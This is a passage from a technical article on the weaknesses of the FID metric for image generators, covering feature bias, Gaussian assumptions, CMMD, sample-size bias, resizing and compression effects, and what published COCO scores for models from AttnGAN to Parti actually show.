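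They say researchers would normally regard a 60% improvement in FID as a major breakthrough. A fall from 5.30 to 1.78 is about 1.6 halvings. If FID had been halving every two years, an analyst using a logarithmic scale would record just over three years of progress, although the images came from the same generator as before.

### How a pre-trained discriminator can create a false break

The resampling was a deliberate attack on the metric, but a similar effect can arise by accident. A discriminator ordinarily starts training with no knowledge of images. *Projected GANs Converge Faster* (Sauer, Chitta and colleagues, 2021) instead gave it features from EfficientNet, a classifier already trained on ImageNet, after randomly mixing them to keep the discriminator from relying on a few prominent ones.

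When each model trained on 10 million images, FID on portraits fell from 7.32 for StyleGAN2-ADA, a refined StyleGAN2, to 3.39. On bedrooms it fell from 6.15, the previous best under the same conditions, to 1.52. On one collection, training time fell from five days to less than three hours. The gains were smaller against the best scores from longer training, which were 3.62 on portraits and 2.65 on bedrooms.

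Sauer and colleagues also reported that the model sometimes drew faces with wrong proportions and visible flaws "even at state-of-the-art FID". Kynkäänniemi and colleagues followed this up by comparing a version of the model, Projected FastGAN, with StyleGAN2 at a stage when the two had roughly equal FIDs and covered a similar share of the real portraits' variety. Projected FastGAN's faces were visibly more distorted, and its CLIP distance was much higher.

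Bow ties can illustrate the likely mechanism. Suppose they are common in the real portraits and rare in the generated ones. EfficientNet's features then differ between the two sets, and the discriminator can use the difference to tell them apart. The generator learns to draw more bow ties, or at least shapes that a classifier labels as bow ties. Inception's features respond to the same shapes, so FID falls whether or not the faces improve. On a chart, the fall would appear as a break in the month when researchers adopted the new discriminator.

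Sauer and colleagues foresaw part of this problem and avoided using Inception as the discriminator's network so that their model would not be tuned to FID. The resampling experiment suggests that this precaution is too weak, because selecting images with Inception also lowered the ResNet-50 distance by 37%. Sauer and colleagues also computed distances with networks not trained on ImageNet, and these ranked the models in the same order as FID. The ranking supports a real improvement, but the size of the improvement depends on the network used. The table compares StyleGAN2-ADA with the Projected GAN, using the scores in their appendix, which lists the portrait model at 3.08 instead of 3.39.

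| Collection | FID | Change | CLIP distance | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR (rendered shapes) | 10.17 to 0.89 | −91% | 4.70 to 0.80 | −83% |
| FFHQ (portraits) | 7.32 to 3.08 | −58% | 10.3 to 7.55 | −27% |
| Cityscapes (street scenes) | 8.35 to 3.41 | −59% | 5.88 to 2.96 | −50% |
| LSUN Bedroom | 11.53 to 1.52 | −87% | 42.12 to 11.97 | −72% |
| LSUN Church | 5.85 to 1.59 | −73% | 15.85 to 13.71 | −14% |

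The CLIP distance falls by a smaller percentage than FID on all five collections, and on churches it falls by only a fifth as much, though percentages from two feature spaces are not strictly comparable because each distance has its own floor. *BRICS* (2023) found a sharper conflict in its own comparison of generators, where Projected GAN had the best FID and the worst CLIP distance of all methods.

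A better defence of the low FIDs is that they reflect variety, which people have trouble judging. Sauer and colleagues asked 28 people to rank sheets of nine images by realism and diversity. The rankings mostly agreed with FID, except for portraits. Sauer and colleagues point out that nine images are too few to show a model's variety, which was where their model had improved most. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues tried to rule out this explanation by choosing models with similar measured variety. But they concede that the usual measures of variety also take their features from ImageNet classifiers, so the models' variety may differ more than those measures suggest.

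### What a mean and a covariance leave out

Even with perfect features, FID's other assumption, that the features follow a Gaussian distribution, could still be wrong. *Rethinking FID* (Jayasumana, Ramalingam and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a two-dimensional example. The real data form a round Gaussian cloud centred on the origin, with variance σ² in each direction. The generated data come from four smaller, equally likely clouds centred at (λ, 0), (0, λ), (−λ, 0) and (0, −λ).

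Moving the centres outwards would normally increase the overall variance, so the small clouds have to shrink to compensate. Along the horizontal axis, two of the four centres are at distance λ and the other two at zero, which adds an average of λ²/2 to the variance. The *Supplementary Material for Rethinking FID* (2024) therefore sets the variance of each small cloud to

τ² = σ² − λ²/2

The mean then stays at the origin and the overall variance stays at σ² for any λ. With σ = 1, the four clouds coincide with the real data at λ = 0. Each cloud's variance falls to 0.5 at λ = 1 and to 0.02 at λ = 1.4, where the generated data form four tight clumps around an empty centre. The Fréchet distance is exactly 0 in all three cases.

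If λ rises to √2, the clumps shrink to points. The generator would then produce only four different outputs, yet it would have a perfect score. So FID detects a collapse onto a single output but can miss a collapse onto several outputs whose features have the right mean and covariance. Such a match is harder to get with 2,048 features, because matching the covariance of features that vary in every direction takes at least 2,049 distinct images.

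Real Inception features are far from Gaussian. Jayasumana and colleagues applied three standard statistical tests to the features of 30,000 COCO images, and all three rejected the Gaussian hypothesis with a p-value of zero to machine precision. One test's result was 19,023 standard deviations from the value expected under that hypothesis. The researchers expected the features to fail these tests, because a network that separates 1,000 classes should produce features in many clusters. With so many images, though, such tests will reject the hypothesis even when the departure from a Gaussian is harmless, so the rejections alone do not show that FID ranks models wrongly.

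When FID's statistics come from very large samples, the Gaussian assumption can make it understate the difference between two sets of features but not overstate it. This is because the Fréchet formula gives the smallest squared distance that any two distributions with the given means and covariances can have. The assumption can still produce a false break in a series of models. If a new model gets the mean and covariance right but the rest of the distribution wrong, its FID falls even though its total error may not have.

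In *What FID Hides*, Chen (2026) started with random noise and adjusted the pixels of 512 small images until the mean and covariance of their Inception features approached those of a sample from ImageNet. The images still looked like noise, but their FID was 24.7, while another 512 real ImageNet photographs scored 58.6 against the same sample (lower is better). Both scores are high because 512 images are too few to estimate the covariance well. When Chen repeated the experiment with CIFAR-10, the noise scored 31.1 and real images scored 76.0.

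This experiment exploits both assumptions because the noise has realistic Inception statistics but no realistic content. The noise also scored well on the Kernel Inception Distance (KID), a rival measure that compares the means, covariances and third-order statistics of Inception features. Chen optimised the images against the same sample that was then used as the reference, which no ordinary generator does. The result proves that images can score below the floor without being realistic, but it does not show how often published scores mislead in this way.

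Chen ran a milder test that is closer to the faults of real generators. Chen moved the features of each of 2,500 real images 10% of the way towards the average, which imitates a slight loss of variety. FID fell slightly, from 19.50 to 19.43, whereas a measure that detected the loss would have risen.

### CMMD and the Muse test

Jayasumana and colleagues proposed a replacement for both parts of FID. Their CMMD takes its features from CLIP, which learned from 400 million images with captions, whereas ImageNet has about a million images with one label each. In place of the Fréchet distance it uses the maximum mean discrepancy, which compares images in pairs. The similarity of two images with CLIP features a and b is

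k(a, b) = exp(−‖a − b‖² / 200)

This is 1 for identical features and falls as they move apart. With x and x′ standing for two different real images, and y and y′ for two different generated ones, the score is

CMMD = 1,000 × (average k(x, x′) + average k(y, y′) − 2 × average k(x, y))

If the real and generated images have the same distribution of features, the three averages are equal and CMMD is zero. If the distributions differ, images resemble others from their own set more than those from the other set, and CMMD is positive. The formula needs no assumption about the shape of either distribution. In the example with the four clouds, the maximum mean discrepancy rose from 0 to 244.9 while the Fréchet distance stayed at 0.

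In practice this advantage is smaller than it sounds. CLIP features have length 1, so two images can never be more than 2 apart, and the exponent in k stays between −4/200 (−0.02) and 0. Over that range the exponential is almost a straight line, so the formula is approximately a multiple of the squared distance between the two mean features. CMMD with these settings therefore responds mainly to differences in the mean. Where it does better than FID, the CLIP features probably contribute more than the lack of a Gaussian assumption.

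The main evidence for CMMD comes from an experiment on Muse, a Google model that builds a picture from tokens, or coded image pieces, and refines it over several passes. Jayasumana and colleagues compared the full model, which makes 24 passes at low resolution and 8 at high resolution, to a version stopped after 20 and 3. Both started from the same random numbers, so the two images for a prompt had the same content and differed mainly in finish. Three people judged which image looked better for each of 1,633 prompts, and a version won if at least two of them chose it.

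| | Full Muse | Muse stopped early |
|---|---|---|
| Comparisons won | 92.5% | 6.9% |
| FID (lower is better) | 21.40 | 18.42 |
| KID (lower is better) | 0.0105 | 0.0080 |
| CMMD (lower is better) | 0.721 | 0.951 |

The worse version scores better on both FID and KID. The gap of 2.98 FID points is almost as large as the 3.12 points between DALL-E 2 and Imagen on COCO. A weakness of the test is that the FIDs come from COCO captions and the human verdicts from a different set of prompts. It also covers only one pair of versions of one model.

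The paper's other experiments gave similar results. FID worsened over Muse's eight high-resolution passes, although the pictures visibly improved, and it worsened slightly in the last two of Stable Diffusion's 100 denoising steps. Replacing a random 20% of the tokens in Muse's finished images visibly damaged them, but FID improved from 21.40 to 18.02, while CMMD worsened from 0.721 to 1.190. Unlike the blur and black boxes that Heusel and colleagues used, random tokens distort a picture's content but leave its textures plausible.

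CMMD has had mixed results since then. Jia and colleagues compared several metrics with human ratings of nine generators and a set of real photographs. The rank correlation with the ratings, where 1 means the same order, was 0.648 for FID and 0.527 for CMMD. For six generators in AGIQA, another set of rated images, they report 0.771 for FID and 0.657 for CMMD. But recalculating those two correlations from the scores printed beside them gives about 0.26 for FID and 0.49 for CMMD, which puts CMMD ahead. *Gram-MMD* (2026) found that CMMD agreed less well than a texture-based measure with human ratings of damaged photographs. In a test with driving scenes, it also found that CMMD can confuse synthetic images with real ones because CLIP's features mainly encode what a picture shows. Both papers promote their own metrics, as Jayasumana and colleagues did.

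### The choice of reference photographs

The features and the formula do not explain every failure. In *Rethinking FID Through the Geometry of the Reference Dataset*, Lee and Pak (2026) kept both fixed and varied the real images. They used Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate pictures for the captions or subjects of six collections, with 15 to 50 denoising steps. Pictures made with more steps generally scored higher on ImageReward, a network trained to predict human preferences.

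As the pictures improved, FID improved on two collections of faces, FFHQ and CelebA-HQ, but got worse on COCO, ImageNet and Flickr30K, a set of captioned everyday photographs. The pattern remained when Lee and Pak switched to KID, and when they took features from DINOv2, a network trained without labels. Changing the network or the distance is not enough to fix the problem.

Lee and Pak attribute the difference to how the real images are spread out in feature space. FFHQ's faces resemble each other, so their features lie close together and vary in fewer directions than the more scattered features of COCO images. Precision is the share of generated images that fall among the real ones, and recall is the share of real images that fall among the generated ones. Changes in FID followed precision more closely on FFHQ and recall more closely on COCO. A change that makes each picture better but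 the set less varied can therefore raise FID on COCO.

Feature density accounted for 71% of the variation between collections in how FID responded to extra steps. This figure comes from six collections, and the two face sets differ greatly from the other four. Among those four, density does not predict the outcome. COCO's features are slightly denser than those of MJHQ-30K, a set of Midjourney images, yet FID behaved worse on COCO. The evidence is stronger for a difference between faces and mixed scenes than for a general rule about feature density.

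Lee and Pak recommend using concentrated collections, such as the face dataset FFHQ, as references. That advice conflicts with the findings of Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, who lowered FID on FFHQ by two thirds without clearly improving image quality. With a collection of faces, FID may track the quality of a single model, but objects such as bow ties and seat belts may still distort comparisons between different models.

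### Where FID remains dependable

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still consider FID useful. They write that a very high value is a fairly reliable sign of failed training, and that FID works well for tracking a single training run. They also found that when researchers adjust a model's settings and FID improves, the images usually improve too. Part of their evidence comes from informal conversations with people who had together trained more than 10,000 generative models.

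The defence is plausible because the design and training data stay the same throughout a run, so any tendency to reproduce ImageNet classes affects all the snapshots similarly and largely cancels out when they are compared. But the defence does not cover every change within a single model. When the Muse test and the experiments of Lee and Pak varied the number of sampling steps after training, FID often moved the wrong way.

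According to Kynkäänniemi and colleagues, FID comparisons become unreliable when the two models differ enough in design or training method. One model may reproduce ImageNet-like details better than the other for reasons unrelated to image quality. They advise checking any such comparison with at least one network that did not learn from ImageNet classes.

### GANs against diffusion models

The COCO record for 2021 and 2022 is a comparison of this kind, because both the designs and the training data changed. The bias could favour either side. A GAN with an ImageNet-trained discriminator gets a lower FID than the quality of its images justifies, which would hide part of a later jump to diffusion models. *When Are Two Scores Better Than One?* (2026) recounts an experiment by Stein and colleagues in which human judges rated diffusion models of faces more highly than FID suggests. But Kynkäänniemi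 and colleagues suspect the same bias when a classifier takes part in sampling, as in the first form of guidance, and that would exaggerate a jump.

In Jia and colleagues' figures for AGIQA, FID hides a large difference between two models. AttnGAN, from 2017, has an FID of 77.7, and DALL-E 2, from 2022, has 77.5, but people gave them average ratings of 0.986 and 2.624, where higher is better. CMMD does separate the two, at 0.180 and 0.097. AGIQA has fewer than 3,000 images, which is too few for a stable FID, and on COCO the same two models have very different FIDs, 35.49 and 10.39. The tie therefore shows that the size of the FID gap between a GAN and a diffusion model can depend almost entirely on the prompts and reference images, not that COCO FID missed the advance.

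A large drop in FID is only limited evidence of better images. XMC-GAN cut FID by 56%, the largest drop in the COCO-trained series, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut it by 42% to 72% on five collections by resampling alone. They did so deliberately, and COCO was not among the five, so their result is not evidence that XMC-GAN's improvement was spurious. It does show that a drop of that size cannot establish a break in image quality without support from another measure. Differences of two or three points, such as the one between DALL-E 2 and Imagen, are even weaker evidence.

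Recomputing the old scores with other features would help if those features suit the models. DALL-E 2 builds its images from CLIP features, so a distance based on CLIP might score it too favorably, for the same reason that FID scores Projected GANs too favorably. Features from a network that wasn't trained on the ImageNet classes can also be a poor choice. *Can We Use Saliency Maps for the Evaluation of Generative Image Models?* (2026) describes a benchmark with extensive human evaluations. Distances based on DINOv2 agreed best with those evaluations, while distances based on SimCLRv2 hardly agreed with them at all, although both networks were trained without labels.

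## Sample size, resizing, compression and blur

Two laboratories can get different FIDs for the same generator, even with the same Inception network and reference photographs, if they generate different numbers of images, shrink them with different software or save them in different file formats. The COCO scores come from many papers, so a difference in any of these choices can look like progress or conceal it.

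### Why a small sample raises FID

Even a perfect generator gets an FID above zero. FID is defined using the mean and covariance of everything a generator could produce, but researchers estimate them from N images. The formula squares the errors in these estimates, so errors in opposite directions do not cancel out. Suppose one feature has a true mean of 0. If one sample gives a mean of 0.01 and another gives −0.01, the errors average to zero, but each adds 0.0001 to its sample's score.

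Chong and Forsyth (2019), in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them*, derive how this bias depends on N. Let I be the true value of an average that the score depends on, ξ the random error in its estimate, and G the function that turns the average into a score. For small errors,

G(I + ξ) ≈ G(I) + ξ G′(I) + ½ ξ² G″(I)

where G′ and G″ are the first and second derivatives of G. Over many samples ξ averages zero, so the middle term disappears. But ξ² averages C/N, where C measures how much the images vary, so the last term remains. With K = ½ C G″(I), the result is

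average FID from N images ≈ FID∞ + K/N

Here FID∞ is the score that an unlimited supply of generated images would get. Doubling the number of images halves the bias.

K differs between models because C depends on the generator's images. In the one-feature example, where real images have a standard deviation of 1, K is about σ² + σ/2 if the generated values follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ. Two generators with the right mean and standard deviations of 0.8 and 1.2 have the same FID∞, 0.04, but their K values are 1.04 and 2.04. A limited sample therefore gives the less varied generator the better score on average in this example.

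Using the same N for every model does not solve the problem. Suppose that model A has an FID∞ of 10 and a K of 50,000, while model B has an FID∞ of 12 and a K of 20,000:

| Images generated | 5,000 | 10,000 | 15,000 | 30,000 | 50,000 | unlimited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FID of model A | 20.0 | 15.0 | 13.3 | 11.7 | 11.0 | 10.0 |
| FID of model B | 16.0 | 14.0 | 13.3 | 12.7 | 12.4 | 12.0 |

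Model A is better, but researchers who all used 10,000 images would consistently rank B first. With 30,000 images, they would rank the models correctly, but the measured gap would be half its true size.

Chong and Forsyth found a reversal of this kind in two DCGANs, an early GAN design, that had identical architectures and differed only in their training runs. One had the lower FID at one sample size, the two were level at another, and the ranking was reversed at a third. Repeating the measurement would not have revealed the problem, because a biased FID can be highly repeatable. When the researchers scored five other combinations of GAN and image collection 50 times each, with 50,000 images per run, the standard deviation between runs was only about 0.04 to 0.06.

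They advise researchers never to compare generators on FIDs from a limited sample. That is stricter than their formula requires, since the ranking can reverse only if the true gap is smaller than the difference between the two models' K/N. For models A and B at 30,000 images, that difference is one point, so the ranking could reverse if the true gap were half a point but not if it were fifteen.

### Extrapolating to an unlimited sample

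FID lies almost on a straight line when plotted against 1/N, and Chong and Forsyth use this to estimate FID∞:

1. Generate 50,000 images and compute their Inception features.
2. Calculate FID for 15 sample sizes, spaced evenly from 5,000 to 50,000.
3. Fit a straight line to these scores as a function of 1/N.
4. Read off the line's value at 1/N = 0.

Model A has an FID of 15 with 10,000 images and 11 with 50,000. Between the two, 1/N falls by 0.00008 and FID by 4, so the slope, K, is 50,000. Extending the line to 1/N = 0 lowers FID by 1 more, to the correct value of 10.

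An FID estimate for an unlimited sample can't be checked directly, so Chong and Forsyth used 50,000 images to predict the FID from 100,000. The predictions closely matched the measured scores. Their estimates were steadier when they fed the generators Sobol sequences, which are spread more evenly than random numbers.

Jayasumana and colleagues measured how FID changes with sample size on COCO. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, a public diffusion model, they needed more than 20,000 images for a reliable FID, whereas CMMD was consistent even with small sets. They also calculated FID∞ for the two versions of Muse in their human test. FID∞ was 20.16 for the full model and 17.19 for the version stopped early, compared with ordinary FIDs of 21.40 and 18.42 from 30,000 images.

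The bias was therefore 1.24 points for one version and 1.23 for the other, which implies a K of about 37,000 for both. With a K of that size, a sample of 5,000 images would add 7.4 points to the score and a sample of 10,000 would add 3.7. Extrapolation corrects for sample size but not for FID's other faults. Because the two biases are nearly equal, the early-stopped version kept its lead after the correction, although people overwhelmingly preferred the full model's images.

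At COCO's usual 30,000 images, the bias is thus about one point for Muse. Two versions of one network naturally have similar K values, so comparing them does not show how much K differs between a GAN and a diffusion model. If one model had Muse's K and the other had twice that, the difference between their FID scores would be off by 1.2 points.

### Resizing

Inception-v3 takes images 299 pixels across, so most images must be resized before scoring. Parmar, Zhang and Zhu (2021) found in *On Aliased Resizing and Surprising Subtleties in GAN Evaluation* that the choice of resizing software can change FID by more than the gap between competing models.

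A program that shrinks an image properly first blurs it in proportion to the reduction, so that each remaining pixel represents the whole area it replaces. With too little blur, fine detail such as hair turns into jagged edges and false patterns, called aliasing. PIL, a widely used imaging library, widens its blurring filter as the reduction grows, but the common FID programs built on PyTorch and TensorFlow, two machine-learning libraries, used a narrow filter of fixed width.

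Parmar and colleagues shrank the portraits in FFHQ from 1,024 to 299 pixels with PIL's bicubic filter and, separately, with other methods, then computed the FID between the results. The photographs were the same, so the FID should have been close to zero. They then scored StyleGAN2's portraits, changing the resizer either for the generated images only or for both the generated and the real images.

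| Resizer | Real faces against the same faces resized by PIL bicubic | StyleGAN2, resizer changed for generated images only | StyleGAN2, resizer changed for both sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIL, bicubic | 0 | 2.98 | 2.98 |
| PIL, bilinear | 0.64 | 4.03 | 2.99 |
| TensorFlow, bilinear | 4.34 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| PyTorch, bilinear | 4.36 | 7.45 | 2.75 |
| Nearest pixel, no blur | 7.43 | 10.67 | 2.68 |

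The jump from 2.98 to 7.45 occurs only when the two sets of images are resized differently, as can happen when one group publishes ready-made statistics for the real photographs and another processes its generated images with different software. If a laboratory uses the same resizer for both sets, the choice of resizer changes the score by only about a quarter of a point on these faces. The change was also small for cats (5.13 to 4.94) and dogs (20.16 to 19.46), but it was nearly eight points on MetFaces, a collection of faces from artworks (65.32 to 57.46).

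Cruder resizers gave better scores. Parmar and colleagues suggest that proper resizing preserves more of the original detail, which leaves more differences for FID to detect. They also found that switching resizers could change which model, or which training snapshot of one model, had the lowest FID.

Aliasing is mainly a danger when software shrinks an image. On COCO, the generated images are usually 256 pixels across, so software enlarges them for Inception, but the reference photographs are typically about 640 pixels across and have to be shrunk. A laboratory that shrinks them carelessly compares its generated images with slightly jagged copies of the COCO photographs.

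### JPEG compression

JPEG compression discards fine detail and some colour information in ways that people rarely notice, but Inception's features are more sensitive to the loss. Parmar and colleagues saved FFHQ's real faces at 256 pixels as JPEGs, using PIL's default quality setting of 75, and compared them with lossless copies of the same pictures. The FID was about 21. StyleGAN2's generated faces scored about 3, so by FID they were much closer to the real photographs than the compressed copies were.

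Compression can also improve a score. LSUN's church photographs are stored as JPEGs at quality 75. Parmar and colleagues tested a StyleGAN2 trained on these photographs and measured an FID of 4.00 when they saved its output losslessly, and 3.48 when they saved it as JPEGs at quality 87. FID fell by 13% because the compressed output contained more of the compression traces found in the reference files. The best setting was 87 rather than 75, which suggests that the generator had already learned to imitate some of those traces.

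COCO's photographs are also JPEGs, so the format a laboratory saves its generated images in may affect COCO FID. The effect is probably weaker than with the faces saved at 256 pixels, because shrinking a larger photograph after compression removes some of the compression artifacts. Parmar and colleagues found smaller effects at higher resolutions for this reason.

### DALL-E against DF-GAN

In February 2021, COCO FID showed no progress from DALL-E, although people strongly preferred its images to those of DF-GAN, an earlier model. DALL-E scored 27.5 and DF-GAN 26.0. These scores were read from a graph, because Ramesh and colleagues did not print the exact figures in the DALL-E paper. They wrote only that DALL-E came within two points of the best earlier model. *CogView2* (Ding, Zheng and colleagues, 2022) also lists DF-GAN at 26.0, while the earlier *CogView* (2021) lists it at 26.5.

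They attributed the deficit to the way DALL-E compresses images. Its transformer chooses one of 8,192 codes for each cell of a 32-by-32 grid, and a decoder turns the grid into a picture 256 pixels across. Each code carries 13 bits of information and represents a block of 8 by 8 pixels, which would take up 1,536 bits uncompressed. Objects usually remain recognisable after this compression, but fur texture, thin lines and writing on shopfronts are sometimes lost or distorted. Even if the transformer chose every code perfectly, the pictures would lack some of the fine detail of photographs, which would worsen their FID. DF-GAN generates pixels without such a grid, so it does not lose detail in this way.

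To test the explanation, Ramesh and colleagues blurred the real photographs and every model's images by the same amount before computing FID. Blurring removes fine detail from both sides and leaves the larger shapes to compare. Ding and colleagues list these scores for several blur radii:

| Model | No blur | Radius 1 | Radius 2 | Radius 4 | Radius 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN | 35.2 | 44.0 | 72.0 | 108.0 | 100.0 |
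| DM-GAN | 26.0 | 39.0 | 73.0 | 119.0 | 112.3 |
| DF-GAN | 26.0 | 33.8 | 55.9 | 91.0 | 97.0 |
| DALL-E | 27.5 | 28.0 | 45.5 | 83.5 | 85.0 |

With the slightest blur, DALL-E moves from 1.5 points behind DF-GAN to 5.8 points ahead. Its lead is larger still at every stronger blur.

Human judges also favoured DALL-E. For each COCO caption, five people compared an image from DALL-E with one from DF-GAN. The majority found DALL-E's image more realistic in 90.0% of cases and a better match for the caption in 93.3%. These figures exaggerate the difference between the generators themselves, because DALL-E generated 512 images for each caption and CLIP picked the best. But the FIDs in the table include the same selection, so DALL-E had a worse unblurred FID even with this advantage.

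Without blur, DALL-E sets no FID record, so no break appears in the trend. With a blur of radius 1, the best score falls from 44.0 for AttnGAN in November 2017 to 33.8 for DF-GAN in August 2020, or 3.7 points a year. DALL-E then lowers it by another 5.8 points in six months. By AI Impacts' formula, this is a small break of 1.1 years on raw FID, or 1.5 years on its logarithm.

Blurred scores from different papers need the same caution as unblurred ones. *CogView* describes the same test. Its model, which uses the same kind of code grid as DALL-E, scores 27.1 without blur, 19.4 at radius 1 and 23.6 at radius 8. In the table by Ding and colleagues, LAFITE falls from 26.9 to 14.8 over the same range. All four models in OpenAI's test score 85 or more at radius 8. The gap is so wide that the laboratories probably applied the blur differently. *CogView*'s procedure also included picking the best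 of 60 images for each caption and multiplying the contrast of the generated images by 1.5. The comparison between DALL-E and DF-GAN is safer because one laboratory measured both models with the same code.

### Why DF-GAN has several scores

Published tables give DF-GAN's FID as both 26.0 and 21.42 because different people measured different versions of the model. *DF-GAN* (Tao, Tang and colleagues, 2020) first reported an FID of 28.92 on COCO. OpenAI scored this early model for the DALL-E paper and got about 26. Tao and colleagues later redesigned the model and published new versions of their paper under the same title. The 21.42 comes from one of these, which cites the DALL-E paper and so must have appeared after it. The final version reports 19.32.

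The FID of 21.42 that Nichol and colleagues and Saharia and colleagues list for DF-GAN therefore should not be dated to August 2020, when the paper first appeared. XMC-GAN had already reached 9.33 by the time the redesigned DF-GAN came out, so 21.42 was never a record. Using 28.92 for August 2020 instead shrinks DF-GAN's break on raw FID from 4.2 years to half a year and increases XMC-GAN's from 1.9 years to 7.8. On the logarithm of FID, XMC-GAN's break becomes 14.8 years, which passes AI Impacts' ten-year threshold a month before DALL-E.

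That result depends on the older GAN scores, which also conflict. Tao and colleagues list DM-GAN at 32.64, while OpenAI measured about 26. For AttnGAN the two sources almost agree, at 35.49 and 35.2. OpenAI's procedure lowered the scores unevenly, by about 6.6 points for DM-GAN, 2.9 for the early DF-GAN and 0.3 for AttnGAN. OpenAI used scoring code from DM-GAN's creators, and a newer copy of that model could account for part of the difference.

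DM-GAN and DF-GAN tie in OpenAI's figures, so the advance from 32.64 to 28.92 disappears. If XMC-GAN's 9.33 is placed after OpenAI's scores for the older GANs, its break on raw FID shrinks from 7.8 years to about one year.

### Which steps on COCO are larger than the error

The change between two published scores combines progress with any change in measurement error:

measured improvement = true improvement + error in the old score − error in the new score

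If both FID scores are too high by the same amount, the errors cancel and a break in raw FID keeps its size. On a logarithmic scale, which shows proportional change, the same bias makes the break look smaller. For example, removing a constant bias of 1.2 points from DALL-E 2's 10.39 and Imagen's 7.27 leaves the gap at 3.12 points but increases the fall from 30% to 34%. If the two papers use different procedures, the difference in error becomes part of the apparent progress and can create a break or cancel one.

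The largest such change on COCO comes from training the model on COCO itself. Ding and colleagues lowered CogView2's FID from 24.0 to 17.5 by training it further on COCO, but people then rated its images lower. *RenAIssance* (2023), a survey of text-to-image models, gives Google's Parti an FID of 7.23 without such training and 3.22 with it. The table below therefore separates the two kinds of score, and it uses DF-GAN's original score.

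| Step | Kind of score | FID | Fall in points | Fall in per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AttnGAN to DM-GAN | COCO-trained | 35.49 to 32.64 | 2.85 | 8% |
| DM-GAN to DF-GAN | COCO-trained | 32.64 to 28.92 | 3.72 | 11% |
| DF-GAN to XMC-GAN | COCO-trained | 28.92 to 9.33 | 19.59 | 68% |
| XMC-GAN to LAFITE | COCO-trained | 9.33 to 8.12 | 1.21 | 13% |
| DALL-E to LAFITE | zero-shot | 27.5 to 26.94 | 0.56 | 2% |
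| LAFITE to GLIDE | zero-shot | 26.94 to 12.24 | 14.70 | 55% |
| GLIDE to DALL-E 2 | zero-shot | 12.24 to 10.39 | 1.85 | 15% |
| DALL-E 2 to Imagen | zero-shot | 10.39 to 7.27 | 3.12 | 30% |
| Imagen to Parti | zero-shot | 7.27 to 7.23 | 0.04 | 1% |

DM-GAN's two scores differ by 6.6 points, or 20%, which gives a rough margin of error for comparisons between papers. Only the steps to XMC-GAN and GLIDE exceed both figures. Each is also more than three times the 4.5 points that mismatched resizers added to StyleGAN2's score, and more than ten times the sample-size bias found in Muse. Something about the images changed at those two steps, but a large fall in FID does not prove that they looked that much better.

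Imagen's improvement over DALL-E 2 is harder to judge. It exceeds the margin as a percentage but not in points, and an error found among scores around 30 may not apply to scores around 10. Published scores near 10 seem to agree more closely. Ding and colleagues, for example, list DALL-E 2 at 10.9 instead of 10.39. If the true margin there is one or two points, Imagen's improvement is real but could be much smaller or larger than 3.12 points. OpenAI made both GLIDE and DALL-E 2, so a change of procedure is less likely, but different K values could still account for much of the 1.85-point difference between them. Parti's 0.04-point lead over Imagen is no larger than the variation Chong and Forsyth found between repeated measurements of one model.

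Blur may also have affected when the drop in FID attributed to GLIDE appeared. GLIDE does not use DALL-E's grid of codes, so some of its 15-point advantage over DALL-E probably comes from restored fine detail. DALL-E had already improved shapes, but its missing texture kept that improvement from showing in FID computed on unblurred images. GLIDE combined good shapes with sharp texture, so its score reflected both at once. A chart of zero-shot FID therefore shows some of OpenAI's progress in December 2021, although OpenAI had made it by February of that year.

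## Saturation on COCO and ImageNet

Imagen and Parti, which Google published a month apart in 2022, have different designs but almost the same COCO FID, 7.27 and 7.23. Their images may have been equally good, or FID may have saturated and lost the ability to separate them. Researchers use "saturated" for three conditions, each of which distorts a trend differently:

- Generated images reach the floor, the score that a second set of real photographs gets. Later improvements barely move the score, so the metric hides breaks.
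- Generated images pass the floor and score better than real photographs. The record can keep falling, but it no longer measures how far the images are from real ones.
- A lower score stops meaning better images. This can happen well above the floor, and the score can then jump while the images stay the same or get worse.

Generated images can score better than real photographs long before they look real. *Semantic Object Accuracy for Generative Text-to-Image Synthesis* (2019) reports an Inception Score of 35.69 for SD-GAN on COCO, where higher is better. Real COCO photographs score 34.88.

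### A floor for COCO

The same paper measured a floor for COCO FID by scoring 30,000 photographs, drawn at random from COCO's training set, against the validation set as if a model had generated them. Over three draws, the FID averaged 6.09, with a standard deviation of 0.05. The Parti paper's table of COCO scores, reprinted in *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), lists a much lower FID of 2.47 for random training photographs and credits the figure to *Make-A-Scene*.

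The gap of 3.6 points is too large to be chance, because repeated draws differ by so little. Both figures come from COCO photographs, so the procedures probably differed. In tests by Parmar and colleagues, a mismatch in resizing added more than four points to the score of identical faces, which would be enough to explain the gap.

Each floor therefore applies only to scores from the same procedure. The 6.09 floor applies to the GAN scores that *Semantic Object Accuracy* computed alongside it, which are 33.10 for AttnGAN, 27.34 for DM-GAN and 24.70 for the paper's own best model. *LAFITE* lists the same scores for AttnGAN and DM-GAN, probably taken from that paper. The 2.47 floor is probably the better fit for the 2022 models, though the scores in that table come from several laboratories, which may have used different procedures.

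The choice of floor can change which step is the largest break in the zero-shot series. The table below shows how many times each step halved the distance to the floor.

| Zero-shot step | No floor | Floor of 2.47 | Floor of 6.09 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAFITE to GLIDE | 1.14 | 1.32 | 1.76 |
| GLIDE to DALL-E 2 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.52 |
| DALL-E 2 to Imagen | 0.52 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

With a floor of 2.47, GLIDE made the largest advance, in December 2021. With a floor of 6.09, Imagen did, in May 2022.

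If the floor is 2.47, zero-shot models had not reached it by mid-2022, because Imagen and Parti were still almost five points above it. Parti came within 0.75 points after further training on COCO. Human judges also found room for improvement. Saharia and colleagues showed people Imagen's picture and the original photograph for 200 COCO captions and asked which looked more real. A perfect generator's pictures would be chosen 50% of the time. People chose Imagen's 39.5% of the time, and 43.9% of the time when the captions did not mention people.

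COCO's captions, however, had become too easy. People rated how well the captions described the pictures on a scale of 0 to 100, and gave Imagen's images 91.4 and the real photographs 91.9, a difference within the margin of error. Saharia and colleagues also compared a version of Imagen that encoded captions with the language model T5-XXL to one that used CLIP's text network. The two had similar FIDs on COCO, but people preferred the T5-XXL version in all 11 categories of DrawBench, a set of 200 harder prompts. COCO FID would not have shown this improvement even if its floor had been zero.

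### Real images with a bad FID

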